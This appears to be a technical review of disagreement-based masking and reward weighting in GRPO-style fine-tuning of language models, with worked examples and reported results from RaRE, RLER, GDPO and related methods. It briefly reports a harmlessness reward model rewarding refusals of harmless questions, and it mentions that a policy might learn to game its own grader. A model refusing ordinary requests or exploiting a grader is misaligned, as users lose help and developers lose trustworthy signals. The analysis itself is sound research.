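A mask can use the same disagreement score either to drop the samples with the most disagreement or to keep them. RaRE, from Liu and colleagues, drops the rollouts on which its judges differ most, whereas a pilot experiment by Afrin and Shihab selects the prompts with the most disagreement. Which choice is better depends on the reward that comes with the sample. AERO can train on high-disagreement samples because the oracle labels them first. Without new labels, a mask that keeps these samples concentrates training on the scores that vary most across reward models.

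Keeping only contested rollouts also works badly with GRPO. In the earlier example, A is by far the most contested rollout. If only A is kept, there is no other rollout to compare it with, so its advantage is 0. If A and B are kept, with mean scores of 0.6 and 0.7 across the three models, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and 1. It would give them the same advantages if the gap between their scores were 0.001 instead of 0.1. Selecting whole prompts avoids this because every selected group keeps all its rollouts.

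### Where the mask acts

Published methods put the mask in four different places. Three of them appear as switches in this version of the GRPO objective:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{p_x}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i\,m_i\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,m_i\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,k_i\,\mathrm{KL}_i\Big)\right]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the policy's current probability for rollout $i$ divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. Clipping the ratio to within $\epsilon$ of 1 limits the gain from any one step. The full objective applies the ratio to each token and averages over tokens. Ordinary GRPO sets $p_x$, $m_i$ and $k_i$ to 1. The fourth place a mask can act is on the reward, before GRPO computes $\hat A_i$.

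| What the mask changes | Setting for a contested sample | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The mean reward of the unmasked rollouts replaces $r_i$ | RaRE |
| Advantage | $m_i = 0$ | GD2PO |
| Whole prompt | $p_x = 0$ | DAPO, with a different criterion |
| KL penalty | $k_i = 1$, with 0 for all other samples | GARDO |

DAPO filters prompts by correctness, without measuring disagreement. As Liu and colleagues explain in the GD2PO paper, it drops prompts whose responses are all correct or all incorrect. Every advantage in such a group is already 0, so dropping the group loses no training signal. A disagreement mask that drops whole groups would lose signal in the example, where it would discard B, C and D, on which the models largely agree, because they disagree on A.

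If $\beta$ is above 0, setting a rollout's reward to the mean or its advantage to 0 does not completely remove its effect on the update, because the KL penalty still applies to it.

GARDO, from He and colleagues, does not change the advantages of contested samples and applies the KL penalty only to those samples. How much this restrains a contested rollout depends on the form of the penalty. GRPO for language models usually estimates it for each token as $\gamma - \log\gamma - 1$, where $\gamma$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. Differentiating this shows that the penalty acts like adding $\beta(\gamma-1)$ to the token's advantage. If the policy has doubled a token's probability, $\gamma$ is 0.5, and with *DeepSeekMath*'s $\beta$ of 0.04 the penalty adds −0.02. However far the policy raises the probability, the added term never falls below −0.04,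 while A's advantage is 0.53. A language model would need a larger $\beta$ for this kind of mask to hold back a response like A. GARDO trains image generators, so this arithmetic does not directly apply to it.

### Setting the threshold

RaRE and GD2PO compare each rollout with a fixed threshold, while GARDO penalises roughly the most uncertain 10% of samples in each batch. AERO uses Otsu's method to recompute its threshold for every batch.

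These rules can flag different samples from the same scores. The three models' scores have a range of 0.9 for A, 0.4 for B, and 0.2 for both C and D. A fixed limit of 0.30, one of RaRE's settings, flags A and B, while flagging the top quarter or using Otsu's method flags only A. If all four ranges were ten times smaller, the fixed limit would flag nothing, but the other two rules would still flag A.

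A mask that removes samples above a fixed disagreement limit needs scores on a stable, calibrated scale, while one that removes the fraction of each batch with the most disagreement needs only a reliable ranking. Using a fraction also caps how much data the mask can remove, but the mask removes that much even from a batch with hardly any disagreement.

### Masking one response out of four

Suppose the mask flags only A. The advantages become:

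| Treatment | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.53 | 1.07 | 0 | −1.60 | 0 |
| Replace A's reward | 0 | 1.31 | 0.19 | −1.50 | 0 |
| Multiply A's advantage by 0 | 0 | 1.07 | 0 | −1.60 | −0.53 |
| Remove the prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add a KL penalty to A | 0.53 | 1.07 | 0 | −1.60 | 0 |

RaRE's rule gives A the mean reward of B, C and D, which is 0.467. The group mean then also becomes 0.467, so A's advantage is exactly 0. Substituting the original group mean of 0.5 would instead leave A with an advantage of 0.14.

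The substitution also affects C. Its score of 0.5 used to equal the group mean and now lies above it, so its advantage rises from 0 to 0.19 and the update makes C more likely, even though none of C's scores has changed. If the other mean scores are right, 0.19 is the correct advantage only if A's true quality equals the average of the other three. If A is really worth 0.9, as models 1 and 2 scored it, C is a below-average response and its advantage should be −0.29. If A is worth 0, C's advantage should be 0.56.

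Replacing A's reward shifts A's share of the update to the remaining rollouts rather than shrinking the update, because GRPO's squared advantages always add up to the group size unless all the rewards are equal. This matters more when few rollouts remain. The fixed limit of 0.30 also flags B, which leaves only C and D, with advantages of 1.41 and −1.41. The update then favours C, a middling response, more strongly than the unmasked update favoured B, which had the highest mean score.

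Multiplying A's advantage by 0 leaves the other three unchanged, but the advantages now sum to −0.53. In a toy policy with one adjustable number, or logit, for each possible response, an update changes the logit of an unsampled response $y$ in proportion to $-\pi(y)\sum_i \hat A_i$. In ordinary GRPO the sum is 0, so these logits don't change. A negative sum raises them, which moves probability from the sampled responses to ones that no reward model has scored. If the mask had flagged D instead, the sum would be 1.60 and probability would move toward the sampled responses.

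An unbalanced sum can also make the update noisier. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026), which rescales advantages in models that handle images and text, proves that adding a constant $\mu$ to every advantage leaves the expected update unchanged but adds variance that grows with $\mu^2$ when $\mu$ is large. This result gives a sense of scale, although zeroing one advantage is not quite the same as adding a constant. Zeroing A gives a mean advantage of −0.13. If the size of a rollout's gradient is unrelated to its advantage, a shift of that size adds about 2% to the variance. Zeroing D instead would give a mean of 0.40 and add about 16%.

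Some evidence supports recomputing the advantages after selection. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) trains on a subset of each group of rollouts. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, normalising within the subset, which keeps the sum of the advantages at 0, led to better performance than normalising over the full group before selection. The comparison covers one model and one dataset, and the method chooses rollouts for the spread of their rewards, not for agreement among reward models.

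Normalising over B, C and D alone gives advantages of 1.14, 0.16 and −1.30. *CARE What Fails* (2025) normalises this way, then multiplies the advantages by $\sqrt{G/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the number of rollouts kept, so that groups of different sizes have equally large updates. In the example the factor is $\sqrt{4/3}$, which gives 1.31, 0.19 and −1.50, the same advantages as RaRE's substitution. GD2PO instead shrinks the update for prompts that have lost many rollouts.

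### What masking costs

A mask leaves less data to learn from. In the GD2PO paper, Liu and colleagues estimate the effect by assuming that the $\kappa$ surviving rollouts make independent contributions to the update, each with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The update adds these up and divides by $G$, so its mean is $\kappa\mu/G$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{\kappa}\,\sigma/G$. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

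$$\frac{\kappa|\mu|/G}{\sqrt{\kappa}\,\sigma/G} = \sqrt{\kappa}\,\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma}$$

Dropping two of eight rollouts lowers $\sqrt{\kappa}$ by 13%. To break even, the ratio $|\mu|/\sigma$ must be 15% higher among the remaining rollouts than in the full group. Dropping half the rollouts requires a 41% increase. This calculation leaves out the effect of computing the group's mean and standard deviation from fewer rollouts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that these statistics are noisy in small batches.

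A smaller group can still give a better update if the right rollouts are dropped. *Expand and Prune* (2025) found that, in image generation, a small subset with widely spread rewards can outperform a larger, unfiltered group. In the example, its rule would keep A, B and D and drop C, whose advantage is already 0. A disagreement mask would drop A, which is useful for the update if its reward is correct.

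Masking also changes what the policy optimises. Let $m(y)$ be 0 for contested responses and 1 for all others, and let $b$ be a fixed baseline. The expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\,m(y)\,(r(y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\,\big]$$

Masking contested responses produces the same update as ordinary training would if each of them had a reward of exactly $b$. The mask therefore treats them as average and does not steer the policy away from them, so the update still favors them over any response that the models agree is poor. A disagreement penalty, like the one Afrin and Shihab tested on GSM8K, can steer the policy away from contested responses. For example, subtracting one standard deviation from A's mean score would lower it from 0.6 to 0.18, well below the group's average, and the policy would learn to avoid A.

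A mask can also shift the baseline. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that updating only on selected groups biases the advantages whenever the selection changes the expected group mean, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias. Suppose a policy solves a problem 25% of the time, and the developer drops every group of four answers that are all right or all wrong. The remaining groups have an average success rate of 36%, so the baseline is too high. A disagreement mask causes a similar bias if the samples the reward models disagree on tend to have higher or lower rewards than the rest.

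A mask changes as the policy changes, even when the reward models are fixed. If disagreement grows during training, as it did in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, more and more rollouts will probably exceed a fixed limit. In GD2PO's tool-use experiments, conflicts between rewards faded early for some base models and lasted longer or peaked later for others.

A relative threshold has a different problem, which is that the effective reward for B depends on which other responses are in the batch. If the next batch contains no response like A, a rule that flags the quarter of responses with the most disagreement may flag B, even though B's scores haven't changed.

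### Soft weights

A hard mask ignores a rollout just over the threshold and fully trusts one just under it. A weight between 0 and 1 avoids this jump. UARM, from Pan and colleagues, calculates each advantage as

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma_s}$$

where $\mu$ is now the group's mean reward and $\sigma_i^2$ is the estimated noise in the reward of rollout $i$. The signal variance $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the group's rewards minus the average noise, with a floor just above 0. A noisier reward has a lower weight. The formula also counters GRPO's magnification of small gaps. If the rewards vary no more than noise alone would explain, $\sigma_s$ is close to 0 and so are all the advantages.

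Pan and colleagues illustrate the method with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A concise, useful answer scores 8, while a repetitive one full of buzzwords scores 20 and raises the group's mean to 9. GRPO gives the concise answer an advantage of −0.15 and the repetitive one 1.66. UARM marks the high score as unreliable and reduces the repetitive answer's advantage to almost 0.

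However, UARM's formula reduces the repetitive answer's weight but still includes its reward in the mean of 9, so the concise answer keeps a negative advantage. The other two responses score even lower, so the update makes all three less likely. Leaving the repetitive answer out of the mean, as RaRE's substitution would, lowers the mean to 5.3 and gives the concise answer a positive advantage.

Soft weights also change the effective training distribution. *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (2026) weights whole prompts by uncertainty and acknowledges that this biases the update in exchange for lower variance. It reports less variable training than with plain GRPO but leaves convergence analysis to future work.

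*SPAR* (2026) compares soft weights with hard filtering in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed record of past actions. The filter removes actions with low estimated advantages rather than actions on which reward models disagree. Soft weights did much better in a large simulated maze, because the hard filter could discard moves that looked unpromising but connected parts of the maze. On a pen-handling task, soft weights reached the highest score, but hard filtering gave steadier results when a temperature setting changed. The maze result suggests a risk for disagreement masks, which may remove a contested rollout that is the policy's only example of a useful new approach.

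### An earlier mask for simulated robots

Keeping only the samples on which models agree is older than GRPO. *Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2020) used this approach to train simulated robots. Its method, masked model-based actor-critic (M2AC), trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict the result of each action, and the policy learns partly from the steps that these networks predict. Prediction errors build up over a long predicted sequence, so M2AC keeps only the steps on which the networks agree.

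For each step, M2AC picks one network at random to make the prediction and measures the KL divergence between that prediction and the combined prediction of the others. It ranks a batch of steps by this score and keeps the fraction $w$ with the least disagreement. Ranking requires only that disagreement tends to rise with error. M2AC keeps half the steps when each sequence is one step long. In ten-step sequences, the share falls from 45% at the first step to 5% at the last.

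On standard tasks, M2AC performed about as well as the best method without imagined data while using roughly a fifth as many real steps. MBPO, a similar method without a mask, got much worse as the imagined sequences grew longer, while M2AC sometimes improved. However, M2AC also got worse with longer sequences on a walking task with added noise. The choice of $w$ made little difference, except that keeping 90% of the steps lowered performance on long sequences.

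On most tasks, M2AC also outperformed STEVE, which gives imagined sequences soft weights. But the two methods train the policy with different algorithms, so this result does not show that hard masks are better. Pan and colleagues also cite Kalweit and Boedecker (2017), who took the opposite approach and used imagined data only when the network estimating future rewards was uncertain.

M2AC has two safeguards that RLHF usually lacks. Its policy also trains on real steps, so it still has accurate data when the mask removes imagined ones. Its prediction networks keep training on new real data, which can resolve their disagreements. In RLHF with fixed reward models and no oracle, the policy has no true rewards to train on, and the mask keeps excluding a type of response for as long as the models disagree about it.

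## What happens when disputed rollouts are dropped?

RaRE uses two fixed judges instead of an oracle and drops a rollout from the update when their grades for it differ too much. Liu and colleagues report sizeable gains from dropping these rollouts on a medical benchmark, but the gains come from single training runs.

### Two judges and a written rubric

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on medical questions and, in separate runs, on science questions. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. At every step the model generated 8 rollouts for each of 8 prompts, and both judges rated each rollout against the whole rubric. Each run lasted 100 steps, for a total of 6,400 rollouts. Training used no KL penalty, so a dropped rollout had no direct effect on the update.

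RaRE can also weight the judges by their confidence:

1. Each judge outputs a single digit from 1 to 5 as its rating.
2. RaRE reads the probabilities that judge $j$ assigned to the five digits and rescales them to add up to 1.
3. From these probabilities it computes the judge's expected rating $E_j$ and the variance $V_j$.
4. The judge's weight is $c_j = 1/(1+V_j)$, and the reward is the weighted average of the expected ratings, divided by 5:

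$$r = \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{\sum_j c_j E_j}{\sum_j c_j}$$

Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a rating of 4, while another splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. The first judge has a variance of 0 and a weight of 1. The second has an expected rating of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. The weighted average is 3.67, compared with 3.5 with equal weights. Even a judge split evenly between the two ends of the scale keeps a weight of 0.2, so every judge still counts toward the average.

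With a threshold of 0.30, the mask drops a rollout if its expected ratings differ by more than 1.2 points on the five-point scale. It keeps the rollout in the example, whose ratings differ by 1 point.

### Scores on HealthBench

HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Liu and colleagues tested each trained policy on its 3,931 English prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They tried two pairs of judges. The pair that included Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used a plain average of whole-number ratings because that model's probabilities are not accessible.

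| Source of the reward | HealthBench score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.257 | 0.246–0.267 |
| Gemini alone | 0.296 | 0.286–0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 | 0.328–0.349 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 | 0.329–0.349 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged | 0.307 | 0.297–0.317 |
| The same pair with the mask | 0.347 | 0.337–0.357 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 | 0.320–0.339 |
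| The same pair with the mask | 0.364 | 0.353–0.374 |

Without the mask, each pair of judges did worse than its better judge alone. The mask raised one pair's score by 0.040 and the other's by 0.034, which put both above the best single judge. The best configuration also had the highest score on all seven of HealthBench's themes. Its judges cost $4.46 per run. Using the larger GPT-4o as the only judge cost about four times as much and gave a score of 0.335.

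The mask appears less effective in other runs. In one, GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward, and DeepSeek's ratings only determined which rollouts to drop, which separates the mask's effect from the benefit of combining two judges' scores. The policy scored 0.342, only 0.003 higher than with GPT-4o-mini alone and no mask. Another run used both judges and the mask, but with whole-number ratings and no confidence weights. The policy scored 0.295, well below its score with either judge alone.

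The choice of weights had an even larger effect. Liu and colleagues replaced $1/(1+V_j)$ with the probability of the judge's most likely digit. In the example above, both formulas give weights of 1 and 0.5, and therefore the same reward. They differ for other distributions, but both give confident judges more weight. Yet on a subset of 1,000 prompts, the score fell from 0.336 to 0.214, below the untrained policy's 0.266. A modest change to the reward seems unlikely to explain such a large drop by itself.

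### An uneven threshold curve

Liu and colleagues chose the threshold for the Gemini and DeepSeek pair by training with several values and testing each policy on the 1,000-prompt subset:

| Threshold | Rollouts dropped | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0% | 0.314 | 0.295–0.335 |
| 0.35 | 2% | 0.273 | 0.254–0.294 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 0.330 | 0.312–0.351 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.301 | 0.281–0.323 |
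| 0.15 | 14% | 0.251 | 0.233–0.271 |

The paper describes 0.15 as too aggressive and 0.35 as too permissive. The first explanation is plausible, since a mask that drops more rollouts leaves less to learn from. The second does not fit the results, because a mask that is too permissive should give nearly the same score as no mask. Instead, dropping 2% of rollouts, about 128 in a whole run, lowered the score by 4.1 points, while dropping 5% raised it by 1.6 points. If the most disputed rollouts were harmful, removing only those should have helped a little.

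Chance in training is a more likely explanation, and its effect may be large. This pair gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, so a gap of two points gives a disagreement of 2/9, or 0.22, and a gap of three gives 0.33. Thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30 both fall between these values. If the code follows the published formula, both drop exactly the rollouts with a gap of three or more, so the two runs are repeats of the same experiment. Yet their scores differ by 2.9 points, more than the 2.5 points by which the best RaRE policy beat the best single judge.

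The intervals in the table do not cover this kind of variation because they come from resampling the test prompts. They show how much one trained policy's score depends on which questions the test includes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) states the same limitation for its own experiments, which also used one run per setting.

Scores vary much more between training runs on some tasks than on others. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), GRPO's average over six maths benchmarks had a standard deviation of less than half a point across three seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), two fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2 and 68.7, and variation between seeds was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe. Only repeated runs of RaRE could show which case it resembles.

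Answer length may have added to the unevenness. Tests on the 1,000-prompt subset cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, while the main tests allowed 8,192. A policy trained with another judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.322 in the main tests but 0.208 on the subset, where 97% of its answers reached the limit. If a threshold happened to produce a policy that wrote longer answers, that policy would score lower in the sweep even if its full answers were just as good.

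A second sweep, with the DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini pair, offers some support for the threshold of 0.30, which was again the best value. Policies scored 0.331 without a mask, 0.235 at a threshold of 0.25, 0.365 at 0.30 and 0.337 at 0.35. But this curve is just as jagged as the first, with a 13-point difference between 0.25 and 0.30. The policy trained at 0.30 also scored 0.362 on prompts held back from the sweep, so its score does not depend on the particular test prompts, though a second training run might not do as well.

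### Science questions and a different grader

The science results are less subject to chance because Liu and colleagues trained five policies for each setting. They tested the policies on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions, choosing the threshold on one half and reporting results on the other. RaRE averaged 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406. The difference is not statistically significant and amounts to about half a question out of 99.

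The same experiments give firmer support to the mask itself. The DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini pair averaged 0.372 without it and 0.412 with it. In the sweep, all four thresholds beat no mask, scoring from 0.356 to 0.380 against 0.349. But part of the pair's gain only recovers what was lost by adding DeepSeek, the weaker judge, since GPT-4o-mini alone reached 0.400 and DeepSeek alone only 0.345. The best threshold here, 0.40, dropped 24% of rollouts, so a developer cannot assume that a good setting for medicine will suit another subject.

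Multiple-choice scores can also depend on the order of the options. When Liu and colleagues tested one policy per setting on all 198 questions with the options in ten different orders, RaRE averaged 39.3%, compared with 38.4% for the best single judges and 37.0% for the untrained policy. RaRE's lead over the single judges was again not significant.

On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini both trained and graded the best RaRE policy, so the policy could have learned to give answers that GPT-4o-mini in particular scores highly. Liu and colleagues checked this by having GLM-5.3-Flash, from a different developer, grade the same answers.

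| Source of the reward | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, with mask | 0.364 | 0.355 |
| DeepSeek alone | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged, with mask | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 | 0.308 |

The best policy kept nearly all of its lead, so grader bias probably does not explain that lead. But the Gemini and DeepSeek pair fell behind DeepSeek alone, so only one of the two masked pairs still beats every judge used alone. The check did not include the unmasked pairs, so it cannot confirm the gains from adding the mask.

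### Can training reuse the dropped rollouts?

Liu and colleagues also tried to reuse the rollouts they had dropped. They stored each one and returned to it 10, 20 or 50 steps later. They then used the change in the policy's probability of generating that rollout as a new label in an additional loss term.

None of the reuse variants improved scores. For the Gemini and DeepSeek pair, scores on the 1,000-prompt subset were 0.284, 0.248 and 0.264, compared with 0.295 without reuse. For the other pair, they were between 0.279 and 0.286, compared with 0.336. The second comparison is probably unfair, because the reuse runs trained only small LoRA adapters, while the 0.336 appears to come from training the whole model. In other runs, training the whole model by itself raised scores by about 3 points.

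The failure is only weak evidence about whether the dropped rollouts contain useful information. The new label measures how far training has moved the policy towards a response, without checking the response again. If the policy had drifted towards bad behaviour, its bad rollouts would get favourable labels. Unlike this method, AERO adds new information by querying an oracle.

### Keeping minority answers in self-rewarding training

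*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) selects rollouts by disagreement in a setting without a judge. In self-rewarding training, a policy answers the same question many times and gets a reward for giving its most common answer. This works when that answer is right, but otherwise it makes the policy more confident in its mistake.

Their method, RLER, has several policies vote together, two by default. Suppose each policy answers a maths problem eight times, and of the 16 answers, ten are "12", four are "15" and two are "9". RLER treats "12" as the majority answer and then does the following:

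1. It estimates confidence in the majority from its share of the votes, adjusted for how probable each policy found its own words. Without the adjustment, the confidence here is 10/16, or 0.625.
2. It blends two rewards. One is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for others, and its weight is the confidence. The other is the answer's share of the votes. The blend gives "12" a reward of 0.86, "15" a reward of 0.09 and "9" a reward of 0.05.
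3. It keeps a number of majority rollouts equal to the confidence times eight, which is 5 of the 10 here.
4. For each minority answer, it allows up to eight times one minus the answer's share. The limits are 6 for "15" and 7 for "9", so all of those rollouts stay.

RaRE would remove disputed rollouts, whereas RLER removes some of the majority rollouts and keeps the minority ones. RLER can still penalise a minority answer it keeps, because Tan and colleagues select rollouts after computing the advantages. In the example, the advantages are 0.77 for "12", −1.25 for "15" and −1.37 for "9". The selection halves the total push towards "12" and leaves the push away from "15" unchanged. If "15" is the correct answer, the policy still learns to avoid it, though training reinforces "12" less.

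In the main experiment, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 maths problems without using the answers. Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 25.7% to 37.5%. The best competing self-rewarding method reached 35.3%, and training with the correct answers reached 38.9%. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 54.8% to 52.8%, so the policy became more consistent but could not solve more problems.

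The selection rule accounts for a small part of the gain. In an ablation on arithmetic problems with a smaller model, the full method reached 71.5%, and removing the selection lowered this to 69.6%. Also removing the blended reward lowered it to 67.6%, and then replacing the ensemble with a single policy's majority vote lowered it to 57.4%. Voting with several policies therefore added about five times as many percentage points as selecting rollouts by disagreement.

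Tan and colleagues also measured the average error in the rewards of the rollouts the rule selects. When the majority was wrong, this error was 0.505, compared with 0.655 if all rollouts stayed. The rule kept 11.3 of 16 rollouts when the majority was wrong and 12.0 when it was right, though they describe the filtering as aggressive. The rule therefore changes the mix of answers more than it detects bad questions. It also cannot help when the policies confidently share a mistake.

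### When one judge alone is right

A mask that drops disputed rollouts also drops those in which only one judge detects a real fault. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could exclude cases where a single judge correctly flags a safety problem, but they do not measure how often this happens. They advise developers in health and science to audit their trained models separately.

The paper's examples suggest that one reward model may often be right about a disputed rollout. One question asks whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother, and the rubric requires the answer to say clearly that they should not. The rollout argued that overriding the refusal can be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, while a newer DeepSeek model rated it 1.96, which was correct under the rubric. In another case, an answer named the correct hormone but left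 out a required part of the explanation, and the ratings were 4.00 and 2.63.

In four runs with this pair, the mask dropped about 6,500 of 25,600 rollouts. GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.61% of the dropped rollouts, so the mask was mostly detecting GPT-4o-mini's leniency.

Whether dropping such a rollout does harm depends on the rest of its group. The two ratings for the bone marrow answer average 3.48. If the other rollouts average 4.2, the update would have discouraged the answer, and the mask removes that correction. If they average 3.0, GPT-4o-mini's mistaken rating would have made the answer look better than the rest, and the mask keeps the update from encouraging it. The policy doesn't learn about the problem DeepSeek detected in either case.

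Several studies suggest that the stricter judge is usually more accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with the majority vote of three frontier models on individual rubric criteria. In medicine, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. In science, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that language model judges err mostly by accepting what they should reject, and that in one study most of the samples they disagreed on were incorrect.

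In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check feedback on students' programs. Most models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four models judged it invalid caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. However, choosing the threshold of four required human labels, and the study did not train a policy.

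Wrongly accepting a rollout also tends to harm training more than wrongly rejecting one. In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, self-rewarding training on arithmetic ended at 57.6% accuracy. Correcting every reward that was too low raised this to 74.8%, while correcting just 30% of those that were too high raised it to 75.4%.

Always siding with the stricter judge would replace some of the lenient judge's errors with new ones, because strict judges make serious mistakes too. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), a panel of seven judges rejected 33.7% of correct programs when the vote was close, compared with 7.5% otherwise. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) finds that no single judge reliably matches the final human decision on disputed items.

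In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) show how far such errors can spread. They trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". In a training set of 750 questions, one strict judge rejected eleven of twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama-3.1-8B then refused to name 98% of the capitals of former states that it could name before training, though its overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the problem. A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss, because the judges shared this error.

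That result matters for masks because disputed rollouts may also cluster in one kind of question. If a strict judge is wrong about that kind, dropping the rollouts could protect the policy from the judge's errors. But if the judge is right, dropping them could remove most of the correction on that subject while the average score still rises. On 132 HealthBench prompts labelled as emergencies, every policy that Liu and colleagues trained scored below the untrained one: the best RaRE policy by 3.4 points, DeepSeek's by 1.1 and GPT-4o-mini's by 4.9. The sample is too small to attribute the declines to the mask, but it shows how the overall score can rise while scores fall on questions where mistakes are dangerous.

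RaRE's results give one reason not to simply use the stricter judge's ratings. Training on DeepSeek's ratings alone keeps all of its low ratings, but the resulting policy scored 2.6 points below the best RaRE policy, and the gap was similar when GLM-5.3-Flash did the scoring. A more precise test would use both judges, as RaRE does, but give each disputed rollout the lower of its two ratings. If that worked better than dropping the rollouts, the mask would be discarding useful low ratings.

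Developers could also send disputed rollouts to an oracle, but there are so many that this would be expensive. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), three frontier models all agreed on only 81.5% of 454 HealthBench criteria. Checking a random sample of the dropped rollouts would cost much less and would show how often the dissenting judge was right.

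## What if the reward models score different qualities?

RaRE's judges score the same quality. Reward models that score different qualities, such as helpfulness and safety, can give the same rollout different scores that are both correct. Their disagreement then reflects a trade-off between the qualities rather than an error.

Reward models that score different qualities often disagree. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) measured how often two such models ranked a pair of responses in the same order. The responses came from a model trained for neither quality.

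| Qualities scored | Dataset | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | HH-RLHF | 26.0% |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | BeaverTails | 26.1% |
| Humour and helpfulness | BeaverTails | 35.6% |
| Humour and helpfulness | HH-RLHF | 38.3% |
| Summary quality and faithfulness | TL;DR | 43.6% |

Two unrelated rewards would agree on about half the pairs, so the harmlessness and helpfulness models usually prefer opposite responses.

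Part of the conflict on HH-RLHF comes from errors by the harmlessness model. Lee and colleagues found that it rewards refusals to harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second harmlessness model, which they had kept out of training, penalised the same refusals. This problem does not arise on BeaverTails, where the prompts are harmful and refusing is correct, yet agreement between the reward models is just as low there. A conflict between two qualities can therefore be a real trade-off, a mistake by one model, or both, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

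### How adding rewards hides the conflict

Suppose a user asks how to get mould off a bathroom wall, and the policy writes four answers. One reward model scores their helpfulness from 0 to 10 and another scores their safety.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| P: clear steps and a warning not to mix cleaners | 8 | 8 |
| Q: clear steps without the warning | 7 | 3 |
| R: advice to call a professional | 2 | 9 |
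| S: vague steps and a vague warning | 3 | 4 |

The usual way to train on both rewards is to add them up for each rollout and give the totals to GRPO. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reverse the order. They compute a separate advantage for each reward within the group, add the advantages, and then normalise the sums across the batch so that extra rewards do not enlarge the update. Before that last step, the example gives:

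| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness advantage | 1.18 | 0.78 | −1.18 | −0.78 |
| Safety advantage | 0.78 | −1.18 | 1.18 | −0.78 |
| GDPO (sum of the two) | 1.96 | −0.39 | 0 | −1.57 |
| GRPO on total rewards | 1.54 | −0.31 | 0 | −1.23 |

R is the safest and least helpful answer, but both methods treat it the same as an answer of average safety and helpfulness.

GDPO does correct for reward models that score on different scales. If the safety model scored out of 100, safety would dominate the totals and GRPO would rank R above P, while GDPO's advantages would stay the same. GDPO also keeps some distinctions that GRPO loses. With two pass-or-fail rewards and two rollouts, GRPO assigns the same advantages whether the better rollout passes one more test than the other or two more. GDPO's advantages are twice as large when it passes two more.

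Opposite advantages still cancel, however. The GDPO paper describes three rollouts, two of which pass only the first test while the third passes only the second. Each has a total of 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of 0. GDPO's separate advantages are nonzero, but each rollout's second advantage is the negative of its first, so with equal weights they also sum to 0. Liu and colleagues nevertheless present this as a case in which GDPO keeps a signal.

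Normalising each reward separately still helped in the GDPO experiments. On a tool-use benchmark, average accuracy over five runs rose from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8% with GDPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 39.2% to 40.9% for a 3-billion-parameter one.

In a maths experiment in the same paper, the policy earned one reward for a correct answer and another, much easier one for staying within 4,000 tokens. It learned to be brief within about 100 steps, and its correctness fell at first. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. The share of overlong answers fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO.

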